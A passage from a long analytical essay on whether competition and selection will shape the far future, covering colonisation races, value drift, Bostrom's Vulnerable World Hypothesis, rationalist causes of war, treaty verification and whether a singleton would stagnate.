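As a simplified example, suppose that every seed flies 10 light years in 20 years and that one in 100 survives. A new colony can launch one seed immediately, and the number it can launch doubles with each decade it waits.

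| Years before launch | Seeds launched | Seeds that arrive, on average | Distance covered in 3,600 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,024 | 10 | 300 light years |
| 70 | 128 | 1.3 | 400 light years |
| 66 | 100 | 1 | 417 light years |

The colonists who wait a century have far more surviving offspring per generation, but those offspring find the stars ahead already occupied. The winners wait 66 years and then put all their resources into 100 seeds, of which 99 fail. Hanson finds the same result in general: at a stable frontier, an average of only one seed from each oasis survives to found a colony.

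The example also shows how much other pursuits would slow expansion. If a colony in the last row spent a tenth of its resources on art, it would need about another year and a half to gather enough for 100 seeds. A lineage that did this in every generation would be about 7 light years behind after 3,600 years.

Tougher seeds are extremely valuable under these conditions. If only one seed in a trillion survives a journey, a design that halves the risk at every point raises the odds to one in a million. Hanson concludes that colonists would value a million of these seeds as much as a trillion ordinary ones.

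#### What the colonists leave behind

In Hanson's model, some colonists fall behind through bad luck, or stay at an oasis after most of its seeds have gone. They keep their ancestors' values, so they try to catch up with the frontier as quickly as possible and have no interest in building a lasting civilisation. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists use up whatever supports rapid growth and ignore resources that take too long to exploit, which might include most of a star's light and mass. They never settle some oases.

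A great deal of matter would therefore remain, and the loss would mainly be that no one wanted to do anything worthwhile with it.

Hanson suggests such a wave could already have passed our part of the galaxy. A survey of 230 nearby stars like the Sun found that less than 1 per cent of each star's light was intercepted, and his model would explain why colonists had left so much unused. But he also says nothing in astronomy is puzzling if expanding civilisations are extremely rare. The unused starlight therefore doesn't favour his model over that simpler explanation.

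#### Which assumptions matter

The result requires colonists whose values differ or can mutate, colonies that act independently, an expansion that lasts long enough for the fastest to get ahead, and unclaimed oases that are open to whoever arrives first. Hanson thinks property rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds that travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. A singleton that controlled every launch could presumably prevent the race by sending out only colonists who would obey its rules. Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) similarly says that the kinds of colonists who prevail will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

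Hanson acknowledges that his most serious omission may be slower colonists with different values, who could follow the first wave and use what it left. A second wave that started from the same origin and travelled at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would reach about half the volume, since 0.79³ is about 0.49. In an email exchange with Hanson in March 1998, Wei Dai asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between competing regions and leave the interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay that way for long, but said someone would have to build a model to find out.

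The length of each journey also affects how much selection can change colonists. *Space races*, a study of rapid settlement, notes that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. At 10 light years a hop, crossing the Milky Way would take about 10,000 generations. Colonists who flew directly to very distant targets might need only a few generations, and competition among them could favour different strategies.

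### Compete now, spend later

A civilisation with good values might be able to do almost exactly what Hanson's colonists do and enjoy the results afterwards. Shulman argued this in 2012 by imagining two neighbouring civilisations that begin to expand at the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill the universe with rich and happy lives, and the "Locusts" only want to expand. If the Eudaimonians stopped to build a paradise at every star, the Locusts would outpace them. But they can expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then turn their territory over to happy lives.

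The Eudaimonians would have to carry instructions for what to do at the end. Shulman estimates that a self-replicating probe needs so much technical and astronomical data that these instructions might add only one part in a billion to it. Since the probe also needs engines, fuel and machinery, the instructions might slow it by only one part in a trillion. Over a journey of 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, which is a delay of less than four days at close to the speed of light.

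In an endless universe even this would eventually matter, because the faster civilisation would surround the slower one. But the expansion of space puts distant galaxies out of reach, so the race ends after some billions of light years. As unclaimed territory runs out, the reason to burn resources for extra speed disappears, so the Eudaimonians could keep the last oases they reached intact.

Hanson accepted that this could work for colonists who first competed as hard as everyone else, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman thought self-control would be easier to program into a probe than to find in a human.

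A year later, the researcher Paul Christiano made a more general case in *Why might the future be good* (2013). He argues that natural selection does not favour selfishness as such, because anyone who cares about the far future has a reason to survive and gather resources now, whether they want to fill the universe with happy people or with copies of themselves. On this view, selection favours patience, because investors who spend less of their returns end up with more of the wealth, and people who care about the distant future put more effort into shaping it.

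Suppose that everyone earns 5 per cent a year on their wealth. Impatient people spend 4 per cent of their wealth each year and patient people spend 1 per cent, so their fortunes grow by 1 and 4 per cent a year respectively. If patient people start with only 1 per cent of all wealth, they will own half of it after about 157 years.

Christiano gives two reasons why history doesn't look like this. The first is that animals, including humans, mostly act on short-sighted drives, so evolution could make them expand only by giving them drives that led to expansion. The second is that humans can't pass on their values reliably. A foundation, for instance, has to hire staff from the general population, and its aims slowly drift towards theirs. Machines that could plan far ahead and build successors with the same values would face neither obstacle.

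He then argues that people's wishes for the very long run are mostly altruistic. If people with different long-term interests bargained successfully, he would expect the result to be perhaps ten times worse than his ideal, by his standards, but probably not a thousand times worse. He also suspects that altruists would create most of the value in the world even if they controlled only 1 per cent of its resources, because selfish people have little reason to create large numbers of happy new people.

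### Would the values survive?

Patience can serve any cause. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, objects that religious and political fanatics may care about the far future as much as altruists do. He uses the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

A group's share of the population grows when the group spreads faster than average. In one of Crawford's examples, patient altruists start with 1 per cent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, while people who don't care about the far future spread at a rate of 1. If these were the only groups, the altruists would eventually make up nearly the whole population. Crawford then adds fanatics, who start with 0.2 per cent and spread at a rate of 1.8. The altruists' share climbs to just over 20 per cent and then falls, while the fanatics' share keeps rising.

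He chose these rates for illustration, and admits that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster than altruists forever. But he finds it just as implausible that altruists would always spread faster than every fanatical group. Altruists may reason better and find it easier to cooperate, but fanatics recruit well in frightening times and are more willing to seize power. So we may be able to infer from Christiano's argument how long-sighted the winners will be, but not what they will want.

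Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, doubts that anyone's values would last long enough for the plan to work. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, he grants that rational agents would want to preserve their goals, and that a civilisation which once managed this might continue to do so. But he thinks civilisation may never reach that point. The goals of a complex society may be spread across so many interacting parts that there is nothing definite to protect. Digital minds would also be much easier to edit than brains, so without strenuous precautions their values could change faster than ours.

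A mind that redesigns itself also faces the difficulty of judging whether a more intelligent successor will share its aims. If each redesign had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting those aims, the chance that they were still intact would be 37 per cent after a million redesigns and about 1 in 22,000 after ten million. Slower and more careful checking would improve these odds, but Tomasik notes that competition would push rivals to improve themselves quickly, even if that made the process less reliable.

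Tomasik also answers Christiano's related 2014 argument that the distribution of influence might stabilise once machines took on their owners' values and most income came from capital. An owner of 1 per cent of the world's capital could then expect to keep about 1 per cent. Tomasik replies that investments succeed and fail unpredictably, and that revolutions and wars redistribute wealth. These losses are also systematic, because other powers may combine against whoever is leading, and the values common in a defeated country lose influence along with it.

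Bostrom is more optimistic about preventing simple copying errors, because a mind could check each copy against the original before running it. He worries more about learning, upgrades and new combinations of modules, because nobody could fully predict how they would change a mind's character. Banning all of these would produce a static society, which he considers undesirable in itself. The competitors that Shulman and Christiano worry about could also arise without mutation, because some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to have more copies of themselves.

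Private spending on good lives might also fall short even if most people's values stayed the same. Millions of people could want happy, playful minds to exist in the distant future, but each would know that their own contribution made almost no difference, and so might spend the money on something else. Bostrom compares this problem to the way markets undersupply other public goods.

### When waiting works

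Much of this dispute depends on how large a disadvantage good values impose and how many times it is repeated. Suppose two civilisations start out equal, but in each generation one loses a small fraction of its strength relative to the other. This could happen because its values put it at a disadvantage or because some members abandon them. Its strength relative to its rival would be as follows.

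| Relative loss per generation | After 10 generations | After 10,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | almost 100% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | almost nothing |

Shulman's reply to Hanson works if the loss is anywhere near as small as Shulman thinks, or even with much larger losses if settlers travel far enough to need only a few generations. His case is strongest for probes, which can carry fixed instructions and don't need to learn much on the way. Tomasik's doubts apply better to societies of minds that keep learning, trading and redesigning themselves. In such societies, a loss of one in a thousand per generation seems quite possible, and 10,000 generations of copying might take only decades.

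Those societies would probably come first, so values could change a great deal on Earth before anyone launched a probe, which would then preserve the changed values. Christiano acknowledges that the transition to machine intelligence could alter our values in important ways. He put the probability of people handling this well at more than 50 per cent but less than 90. A commenter on his post raised the harder problem that the first minds able to keep their values stable might be too inefficient to survive among rivals, even if they could survive as a singleton. *AGI and Lock-in* gives some support to this worry, because its methods for preserving values rely partly on an institution that can ban its competitors and so can use slow, resource-intensive checks.

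Patient actors also need a time when they can safely stop competing, which a strong defensive advantage would give them. Without such a time, anyone who stops arming becomes a target, so patient actors have to keep putting off the use of the resources they saved. Shulman allowed that the need for defence might spoil plans to use a star's energy slowly over trillions of years, but a civilisation in that position could still use its resources quickly.

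## Whether rivals can avoid war and ruinous competition

Rivals benefit from patience only if they survive. Those that can destroy one another run some risk of doing so every year, and even a small yearly risk adds up to a large one if it never goes away. For example, if a multipolar world had a constant 0.1 per cent chance each year of a disaster that ruins civilisation, it would have about a 90 per cent chance of getting through the next century, but only about a 0.005 per cent chance (0.999^10,000) of getting through 10,000 years.

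The outlook is much better if the risk falls fast enough. If the yearly risk starts at 0.001 and falls smoothly, halving every century, the risks for all future years add up to 0.144 (0.001 × 100/ln 2), and the chance of never suffering the disaster is e^−0.144, or about 87 per cent. But if each halving takes twice as long as the one before, the yearly risks add up without limit, and the disaster will happen eventually.

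| Yearly risk, starting at 0.1% | No disaster in 1,000 years | No disaster in 10,000 years | No disaster ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 37% | 0.005% | 0% |
| Halves after 100 years, again after 200 more, again after 400 more, and so on | 79% | 63% | 0% |
| Halves every 100 years | 87% | 87% | 87% |

Anyone who claims that a multipolar world must end in collapse therefore has to show both that the present risk is real and that rivals can't keep reducing it.

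### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

One reason the risk might not keep falling is that people keep inventing things. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

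Nuclear weapons have not destroyed civilization, partly because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept this secret for long, or collected all the world's glass and batteries. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people today.

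His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

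- States can't watch people closely enough to prevent nearly every serious crime.
- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are selfish, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

A lack of global coordination is most dangerous when a technology rewards whoever attacks first. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers could retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack, largely because neither could find and sink all of the other's missile submarines. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. The side that struck first would have survived almost unharmed, or might have believed it would. In a crisis, each side would have had a reason to attack for fear that the other was about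 to.

Rivalry can also push people into gambles they would rather avoid. Before the first nuclear test, American scientists checked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it would not. Bostrom imagines that they had instead found a 1 per cent chance, and needed ten more years to settle the matter. Everyone would have been better off waiting, but leaders who feared that Germany would get the bomb first might have gone ahead. Such calculations can also be wrong. In 1954, a test that American scientists expected to yield 6 megatons yielded 15, because they had assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute.

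Many small harms could together do as much damage as one large one. If greenhouse gases warmed the planet several times as much as they do, ordinary driving and farming could threaten civilisation. Bostrom suspects that saving less than 1 per cent of their income might be enough to persuade half the population to do something that would be disastrous if that many people did it.

#### Bostrom's remedies

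Bostrom thinks that giving up particular dangerous lines of research could help, but that stopping all invention would be a catastrophe. He doesn't expect much from changing people's motives. Halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might reduce the risk from weapons that anyone can make by only 5 or 10 per cent, because in most cases the remaining half would still be enough to cause it.

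That leaves much stronger policing and global governance. In his example of extreme policing, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers check it. If this cost $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1 per cent of world output. Such policing would not stop states from attacking one another, and it might make their wars worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their own people.

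Bostrom says that preventing such wars requires an institution that can reliably resolve the most dangerous disputes between states. It need not control much else, and a single superpower able to impose a solution in an emergency would be enough. He doubts that states would create this capacity in time if they waited for a specific threat. Both sides in the Cold War knew they might be annihilated, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

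Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He accepts that surveillance and global governance have serious disadvantages but says almost nothing about them. For example, a world government might fall under a harmful ideology and never allow anyone to try an alternative. His paper gives a reason for central control that is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is, but it leaves open whether that reason outweighs the reasons against it.

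#### Could people see the danger coming?

The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the urn makes invention look too random, because technologies build on one another in ways that engineers can often trace. He proposes mapping these dependencies among possible technologies so that people can identify the dangerous ones in advance and avoid developing them. He says that fixing a car can likewise seem hopeless to someone who knows nothing about cars, but not to a mechanic who knows what each part does.

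He also argues that totalitarian governments and ideologies radicalise some of the people who would destroy civilisation, so surveillance that made tyranny more likely could create more of the people it was meant to catch. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

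A novel can't show how large the effect is, and Ćirković presents both ideas as additions to Bostrom's proposals, not as a refutation. A map would help a world that had already agreed to be careful. But rivals could also use it to find new weapons, and if it marked the easiest ways to kill millions, it would help anyone who wanted to do so. Even with a map, rivals would still need to reach agreements and keep them.

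### Why rational rivals fight

War destroys lives and wealth that both sides could have kept by agreeing to the same outcome without fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), a standard work in political science, shows that under very broad conditions there is a settlement that both sides would prefer to war. This leaves the question of why they sometimes fail to reach one.

Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100 to each of them. Country A would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. Any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70, and B the rest, is better for both than war.

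Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states might still fight. One is that each has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to lie about it. For example, A and B might be dividing something worth 100, with each losing 10 if they fight. If A believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, it will want at least 70. If B thinks A's chance is only 40 per cent, B will want at least 50. No division of 100 can satisfy both. They could solve this by sharing what they know, but a weak state gains by pretending to be strong, so neither can simply believe what the other says.

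The other reason is that states may be unable to commit to a bargain. Suppose that A and B agree about everything, including that a new weapon will soon raise A's chance of winning from 60 to 90 per cent. B can expect 40 − 10 = 30 if it fights now, but only 10 − 10 = 0 if it fights once A has the weapon, when A will be able to demand nearly everything. Both would prefer a permanent deal that gave B 35 to fighting now. But nothing would make A honour the deal later, so B may attack now. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to countries that see a rival about to develop superintelligent AI, and argues that the inability to commit creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

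The lecture notes *The Causes of War* add two further reasons for war: some prizes can't be shared, and peace has costs. Two claimants can't split a throne, although, as Assadi notes, they could in principle hold a lottery weighted by their chances of winning a war. The costs of peace may be harder to avoid. An arms race can make war more attractive even if it never makes victory more likely. For example, if each side has to spend 2 a year on weapons to deter the other, while one war would cost it 30 and end the rivalry, more than 15 years of peace will cost more than the war.

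Real leaders also make mistakes. Assadi suggests that the First World War might not have happened if the leaders of Germany, Russia and Austria had realised they were starting a total war rather than a limited one. He thinks AI assistants might help future leaders foresee consequences and negotiate more complicated deals. That would help leaders avoid mistakes, but the two countries in the example above made none.

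### What technology could do about secrecy

Some secrets are dangerous to share. For example, the United States could prove that its nuclear forces would survive a surprise attack by revealing where they are, but that might make them vulnerable to one. Assadi suggests that a zero-knowledge proof might help, since this cryptographic method proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A country might use one to show that enough of its missiles were out of an enemy's reach without giving their positions.

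Such a proof concerns data, and somebody still has to check that the data describe real missiles. A country could enter false positions and then prove something valid about them. Cryptography might therefore reduce how much inspectors have to see, but it could not replace them.

Resolve is even harder to demonstrate. A leader who says she would rather fight than give up a province may be bluffing, and existing lie detectors are not reliable enough to tell. A reliable one would let her prove she meant it. If artificial minds made the decisions, rivals might be able to inspect those minds directly. But Assadi warns against confidence here, because technology might improve deception as much as detection.

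A partial improvement could still prevent many wars. In the two-country example, no settlement exists because the gap between the countries' estimates (40 percentage points) is worth more than their combined losses from fighting (20). If inspections narrowed the gap to 15 points, there would be a settlement both countries could accept, even though each still knew things the other did not.

### Making promises binding

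People keep business contracts partly because courts enforce them. States have no court that can compel them, but they could hand over something valuable in advance. Jon Hovi and his colleagues, whose work Assadi describes, have proposed that countries signing an environmental treaty deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke it. Peace treaties could work the same way.

The deposit must be large enough to deter cheating. If cheating would gain a country 20 and inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of noticing, the deposit must be worth more than 40. This seems manageable for a pollution treaty, but much less promising when a country that cheated successfully would rule the world, because it could then take its money back. States would also have to agree on who holds the money. Automatic escrow services based on cryptography already exist, but Assadi says people mostly use them for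 ransomware and other crimes.

#### Machines that enforce treaties

Rivals might instead build robots together and design them to enforce their agreement. Each side would have to trust that the other had not hidden anything in the design. The 2015 Underhanded C Contest, which asked programmers to write code that looks innocent but secretly does something malicious, shows how difficult this could be. That year the contest worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that tries to reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction, and based its challenge on a real problem in arms control.

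In the scenario, two countries have agreed to dismantle warheads under inspection. A detector measures each object and compares it with a genuine warhead. To protect military secrets, the software reports only whether the two match. Contestants had to write a program that seemed to work in tests but later accepted fakes, letting a country get credit for dismantling warheads it had kept. NTI's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* names Linus Åkesson of Sweden as the winner. According to the account that Assadi quotes, his program changed how many bytes it analysed during a real inspection, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass.

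The contest shows that skilled programmers can hide a serious flaw in a short program, but not how often real inspectors would miss one. To guard against hidden flaws, each country could write its own version of the program and compare the results. Countries could also use a programming language that lets them prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. One of Assadi's colleagues points out that the winning trick might not have worked in such a language, although people could still misunderstand the program they had agreed to.

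Larger systems offer more places to hide something. If a country planted 100 independent flaws and inspectors had a 99 per cent chance of finding each one, there would be a 63 per cent chance that they missed at least one. But they would almost certainly find some of the others and know that the country had cheated. The fear of exposure might therefore protect a treaty better than the inspection itself.

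#### Treaties enforced by AGI

Forethought imagines a more ambitious treaty, which every military and police machine in two countries would obey. Forethought assumes that people can build AGI and give it the goals they choose. An AGI trained to understand the treaty would settle disputed points, and the military and police machines would stop anyone from building machines that did not obey it. The countries could keep the AGI's aims fixed with the same stored copies and regular checks that would protect a world constitution.

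This would solve the problem of the new weapon. Country A could promise B its 35 and keep the promise after becoming stronger, because A's own army would refuse to break it. Forethought thinks both sides might want such a treaty to avoid the waste of war and economic conflict, and the treaty would not have to be permanent.

Each country would have to understand the other's AIs well enough to know what they would do. Forethought considers this possible in principle if researchers learn how neural networks work internally. Some writers go further and expect AGIs to coordinate almost perfectly by showing one another their code and altering themselves so that they can't break a promise. Assadi is unconvinced because, if AGIs resemble today's systems, they may find their own code about as hard to read or change as we find our brains. He allows that they might redesign themselves to be easier to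 read.

Inspectors could check every declared machine perfectly and still miss a hidden factory making others. A country also could not safely hand over its army before its rival did the same, so the handover would need either a great deal of trust or a way to do it in small steps. Technology could therefore make a lasting treaty possible without giving rivals a safe way to reach one.

### Would rivals want peace more?

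Rivals might also find agreement easier if they had less to fight about. Greater wealth gives an attacker more to steal, but also more to lose and less need for the gains. Assadi reports an argument by Ben Garfinkel that wealth reduces the incentive to attack overall, because people's desire for extra money falls quickly as they become richer.

Suppose, for example, that each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare, starting from the income at which life is at the neutral level, and that taking part in a war would double the income of anyone who survived. Someone with twice the neutral income would gain on average as long as the risk of death was below 50 per cent. Someone with about 1,000 times the neutral income would gain only if the risk was below 9 per cent.

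But this protection would disappear if competition drove incomes down to subsistence and lives at subsistence were close to the neutral level. It also depends on the psychology of the decision-makers. Assadi notes that how modern humans value extra wealth is contingent, and future minds may value it differently.

Rivals' moral and political aims might also become more alike. Some disputes that seem to be about values may be about facts, such as which policies reduce poverty, and better social science could settle them. If there are objective moral truths, people might discover them as they discover the laws of physics. Even if there are none, different people might end up with similar values after enough reflection. Assadi offers these as possibilities, and none is a reason to expect agreement before a dangerous war.

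### Order without a ruler

The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people who share a resource will ruin it unless the state manages it or divides it into private property. The political economist Elinor Ostrom showed that the people sharing a resource can often manage it themselves. One of her examples is the fishers of Alanya, who rotate fishing spots daily. Assadi adds that farmers in Switzerland and Japan have prevented the overuse of common land for centuries without relying on the state. Internet traffic also moves between many separate networks, although no central authority can force them to cooperate.

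The Alanya system gave each fisher a turn at every spot, so nobody was stuck with a bad one. It was presumably also easy to enforce, since a fisher who found someone else in his spot would know at once who had cheated. The cheat would gain one day's catch but have to face the same neighbours for years.

World powers can hide weapons much more easily than these fishers could hide a boat. A state that cheats successfully may become too strong for the others to punish, whereas no fisher could have used a few good catches to conquer the rest. The fishers also did not have to defend the harbour against an invasion, because Alanya was part of Turkey.

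The campaign against chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, is a closer parallel to world rivalry because its members were sovereign states. It shows that states can solve a global problem without a world government. But a country that secretly kept making CFCs could gain some money, not power over its neighbours. States have done much worse at controlling nuclear weapons, where disarming could leave a country defenceless if its rivals cheated. The success with CFCs is therefore good evidence that rivals can control pollution, but much weaker evidence that they can control the technologies that decide wars.

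### Is a singleton the only way to control selection?

Rivals that avoided war would still compete, and any that spent resources on things that did not make them stronger could lose ground. In his earlier essay on human evolution, Bostrom argues that if this competition would otherwise eliminate conscious and enjoyable lives, only a singleton could prevent that.

He thinks society could change which minds succeed, for example by taxing minds that outsource most of their abilities and subsidising those that keep a full inner life. A single country could do this within its borders, but it would become less productive, and selection would then favour countries without the policy. If the policy reduced growth from 3 to 2 per cent a year, a rival that started at the same size and kept growing at 3 per cent would be about 2.7 times as large after a century and 130 times as large after five centuries.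 Countries that foresaw this might abandon the policy long before anyone overtook them. A singleton could keep the policy because it would have no rivals.

A singleton that settled space would have to stop its colonies from becoming rivals. Bostrom suggests it could delay settlement until it knew how to make colonists loyal, then check their descendants more strictly as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero. This would work only if the chance fell fast enough, as with the risk of collapse.

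Assadi thinks a world government, strong multilateral coordination, or a strong defensive advantage could each allow people to choose their future. He seems to disagree with Bostrom here, but much of the disagreement is about words. Bostrom counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton, so a treaty strong enough to control selection everywhere might satisfy both writers. Bostrom also describes how a singleton could form without a conqueror. During a war, minds that could verifiably and permanently commit themselves to an alliance might bargain for places in the winning coalition, and those who valued good lives could secure protection in return for their support. He considers this a destructive and dangerous way to reach a result people could have agreed on in advance.

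A narrower treaty could help without creating a singleton. If the powers all feared one practice, such as the unlimited copying of minds, they could ban it and compete freely in everything else. Such a treaty works best when the harm comes from a few practices that inspectors can recognise. But competition tends to move to whatever a treaty leaves out, so rivals might have to keep adding rules until they had something close to a common government.

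The main disagreement is over how hard it is to defend territory. If a country can hold its territory with little effort, a rival 130 times its size may still be unable to conquer it, and its people can go on living as they like. Its share of the world would still shrink, and it would probably lose the race for unclaimed resources. Good lives may therefore survive in some places without a singleton, even if controlling selection everywhere requires one.

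### Assadi's inequality

Assadi uses his three conditions to set a minimum probability for an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world somewhere almost no one would have chosen. If such a future is certain when all three conditions are absent, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

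If each of the three steps has a probability of 0.5, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5 per cent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). To get the minimum below 1 per cent, someone would have to put each probability at about 0.2 or be almost certain that one particular condition will hold. Assadi doesn't recommend any numbers, but he argues that dismissing an evolutionary future requires great confidence about what the world will be like.

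These figures apply only if humanity avoids extinction and uncontrolled AI does not seize power first. If there is a 20 per cent chance of extinction or such an AI takeover, the minimum falls from 12.5 to 10 per cent.

The probabilities also depend on one another. If no world government forms, one likely explanation is that people are bad at cooperating, which makes strong treaties less likely too. Another is that defence is so strong that nobody can conquer the world, which makes the third condition more likely. Someone who separately gives each condition a probability of 0.5 should therefore not simply multiply the three numbers. If the second factor were instead 0.7 and the third 0.4, the minimum would be 14 per cent.

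#### Is an evolutionary future certain without all three?

Assadi finds it hard to see how anyone could prevent an evolutionary future if all three conditions were absent, but this is a weaker claim than saying that such a future would be certain. Competition might happen to favour things that people would have chosen anyway. Patient altruists might win, as Shulman and Christiano hope, and then carry out their original plans. Or good values might be such a small disadvantage that they made little difference before expansion ended. In each case, rivals would compete without restraint and still produce a result that many people wanted.

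Any one of these conditions may not be enough on its own. A world government might permit harmful competition, or dissolve after governing for only a tiny part of history. A strong treaty or defensive advantage might come too late, after competition had changed what people wanted.

Both possibilities fit into one equation. Let q be the chance of an evolutionary future if all three conditions are absent, and r the chance if at least one is present. With 0.5 at each step,

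P(evolutionary future) = 0.125q + 0.875r

Assadi gets his minimum by setting q to 1 and r to 0. If q is 0.6 instead, the probability falls to 7.5 per cent, so the minimum depends on his premise. With q still at 0.6, raising r to 0.2 brings the total to 25 per cent, most of it from worlds where a government, a treaty or a strong defence existed but was not used well or soon enough.

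## Whether a singleton would stagnate

A singleton could prevent ruinous competition but then stop improving, because it would have no rivals. Rivalry pushes states into practices nobody wants, but it also punishes bad government.

A singleton would have no neighbours to overtake it, take in its people or supply it with better technology. As Bostrom observes, its reformers would also have no better-run country to point to as proof that change is possible.

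Several powers would also try different things. Suppose each government has an 80 per cent chance of rejecting an unfamiliar but useful idea. A single world authority would then reject four out of five such ideas. If ten governments decided independently, the chance that all ten rejected a given idea would be about 11 per cent (0.8^10), and once one had adopted it, the others could copy it.

This advantage disappears if all ten follow the same advice. In *Will World Government Rot?*, an essay on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that this is already happening in fields such as medicine, finance and nuclear power, as national elites merge into a global one.

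### Hanson on decay

Hanson's essay also explains why he thinks a world government might rot as it ages, with software as one example. Programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, usually haphazardly, so parts that used to be separate come to depend on one another. Each further change then takes more work, until the owners replace the whole program. (A program with 10 parts has 45 pairs that could interfere with each other, and one with 100 parts has 4,950.) Legal systems become tangled in a similar way. A thorough reorganisation can help, as when the Roman emperor Justinian had the law simplified, but Hanson says that in large software systems the improvement is almost always temporary.

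The studies Hanson cites find that old firms are no more likely to fail than young ones but tend to grow more slowly. An economy can cope with this because new firms take over. Innovation falls when very few firms dominate an industry, or when regulators impose strict rules everywhere. Hanson thinks such rules have held back nuclear power.

He suspects that empires decay too, and later cited a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues that he says shows premodern states decayed with time. A world government, unlike those states, would have no rivals to take advantage of its weakness.

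One of Hanson's examples suggests how a singleton could avoid stagnation. The Earth's biosphere has no outside competitor, yet it has kept producing new forms of life for billions of years because the organisms and species within it compete and replace one another. Human civilisation as a whole has never had an outside rival either. A world order can therefore keep improving without outside competition if its parts are free to fail and be replaced. Hanson leaves open whether a world government would be more like a biosphere or a single organism, and whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay.

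### Europe and China

The best-known historical evidence comes from comparing Europe, which stayed divided after the fall of Rome, with China, which repeatedly reunited. In *Escape from Rome* (2020), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe's division made sustained innovation possible, although it also caused a lot of suffering. He thinks the Roman Empire would most likely have prevented this innovation if it had survived. Rome ruled more than 80 per cent of Europe's population, and no later power has ruled more than about 20 per cent.

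The mechanism is close to the one Bostrom describes. Koyama (2021) explains in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* that European thinkers with unwelcome ideas could flee abroad, and their opponents could not coordinate to silence them everywhere. Scholars also shared a common culture, so ideas crossed borders easily. China's rulers, by contrast, could end a project for the whole country. In the early fifteenth century the Ming dynasty sent fleets on long voyages at enormous expense, then stopped when opinion at court changed. Rivalry gave European states a reason to keep exploring.

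#### What the studies measure

Scheidel compares regions and uses counterfactuals, asking how much of the past would have to change to produce a different outcome. He considers seven occasions between the sixth and nineteenth centuries when someone might have built another empire on Rome's scale, including the Mongol invasion and Napoleon's wars, and concludes that no small change to events would have produced one. He then reviews the leading explanations of modern economic growth, such as overseas trade and a culture of science, and argues that each depended on Europe having no such empire.

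Koyama finds this fairly persuasive but says nobody yet knows how much fragmentation mattered. In *The Great Escape*, Turchin (2020) agrees with Scheidel's main conclusion but is more critical of his methods. Turchin argues that counterfactuals need explicit mathematical models, and that nobody can test an explanation based entirely on something unique to Europe.

Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, do use a mathematical model, but to answer a different question: why Europe stayed divided while China united. They split the world into hexagonal cells that each start as an independent state. Neighbouring states go to war at random, more often where the land is productive, and the chance of conquest depends on terrain and resources. The researchers run each version of the model 30 times. China usually unites, while Europe usually ends up with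 several middle-sized states. Either the location of mountains or the location of good farmland is enough to produce this difference, and removing both eliminates it. When the researchers add random crises, China reunites after every collapse, but a fallen Roman Empire never returns.

Turchin criticised an early version of this model because only 1 of its 49 centres of unification was near Xian, historically the most common centre. The published version produces unifications from that region once it includes the nearby steppe and the area's fertile soils. But even a model that reproduced borders perfectly would not show that division causes innovation. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues cite other scholars for that claim and leave any effect of fragmentation on economic growth out of their simulations.

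#### Evidence from within China

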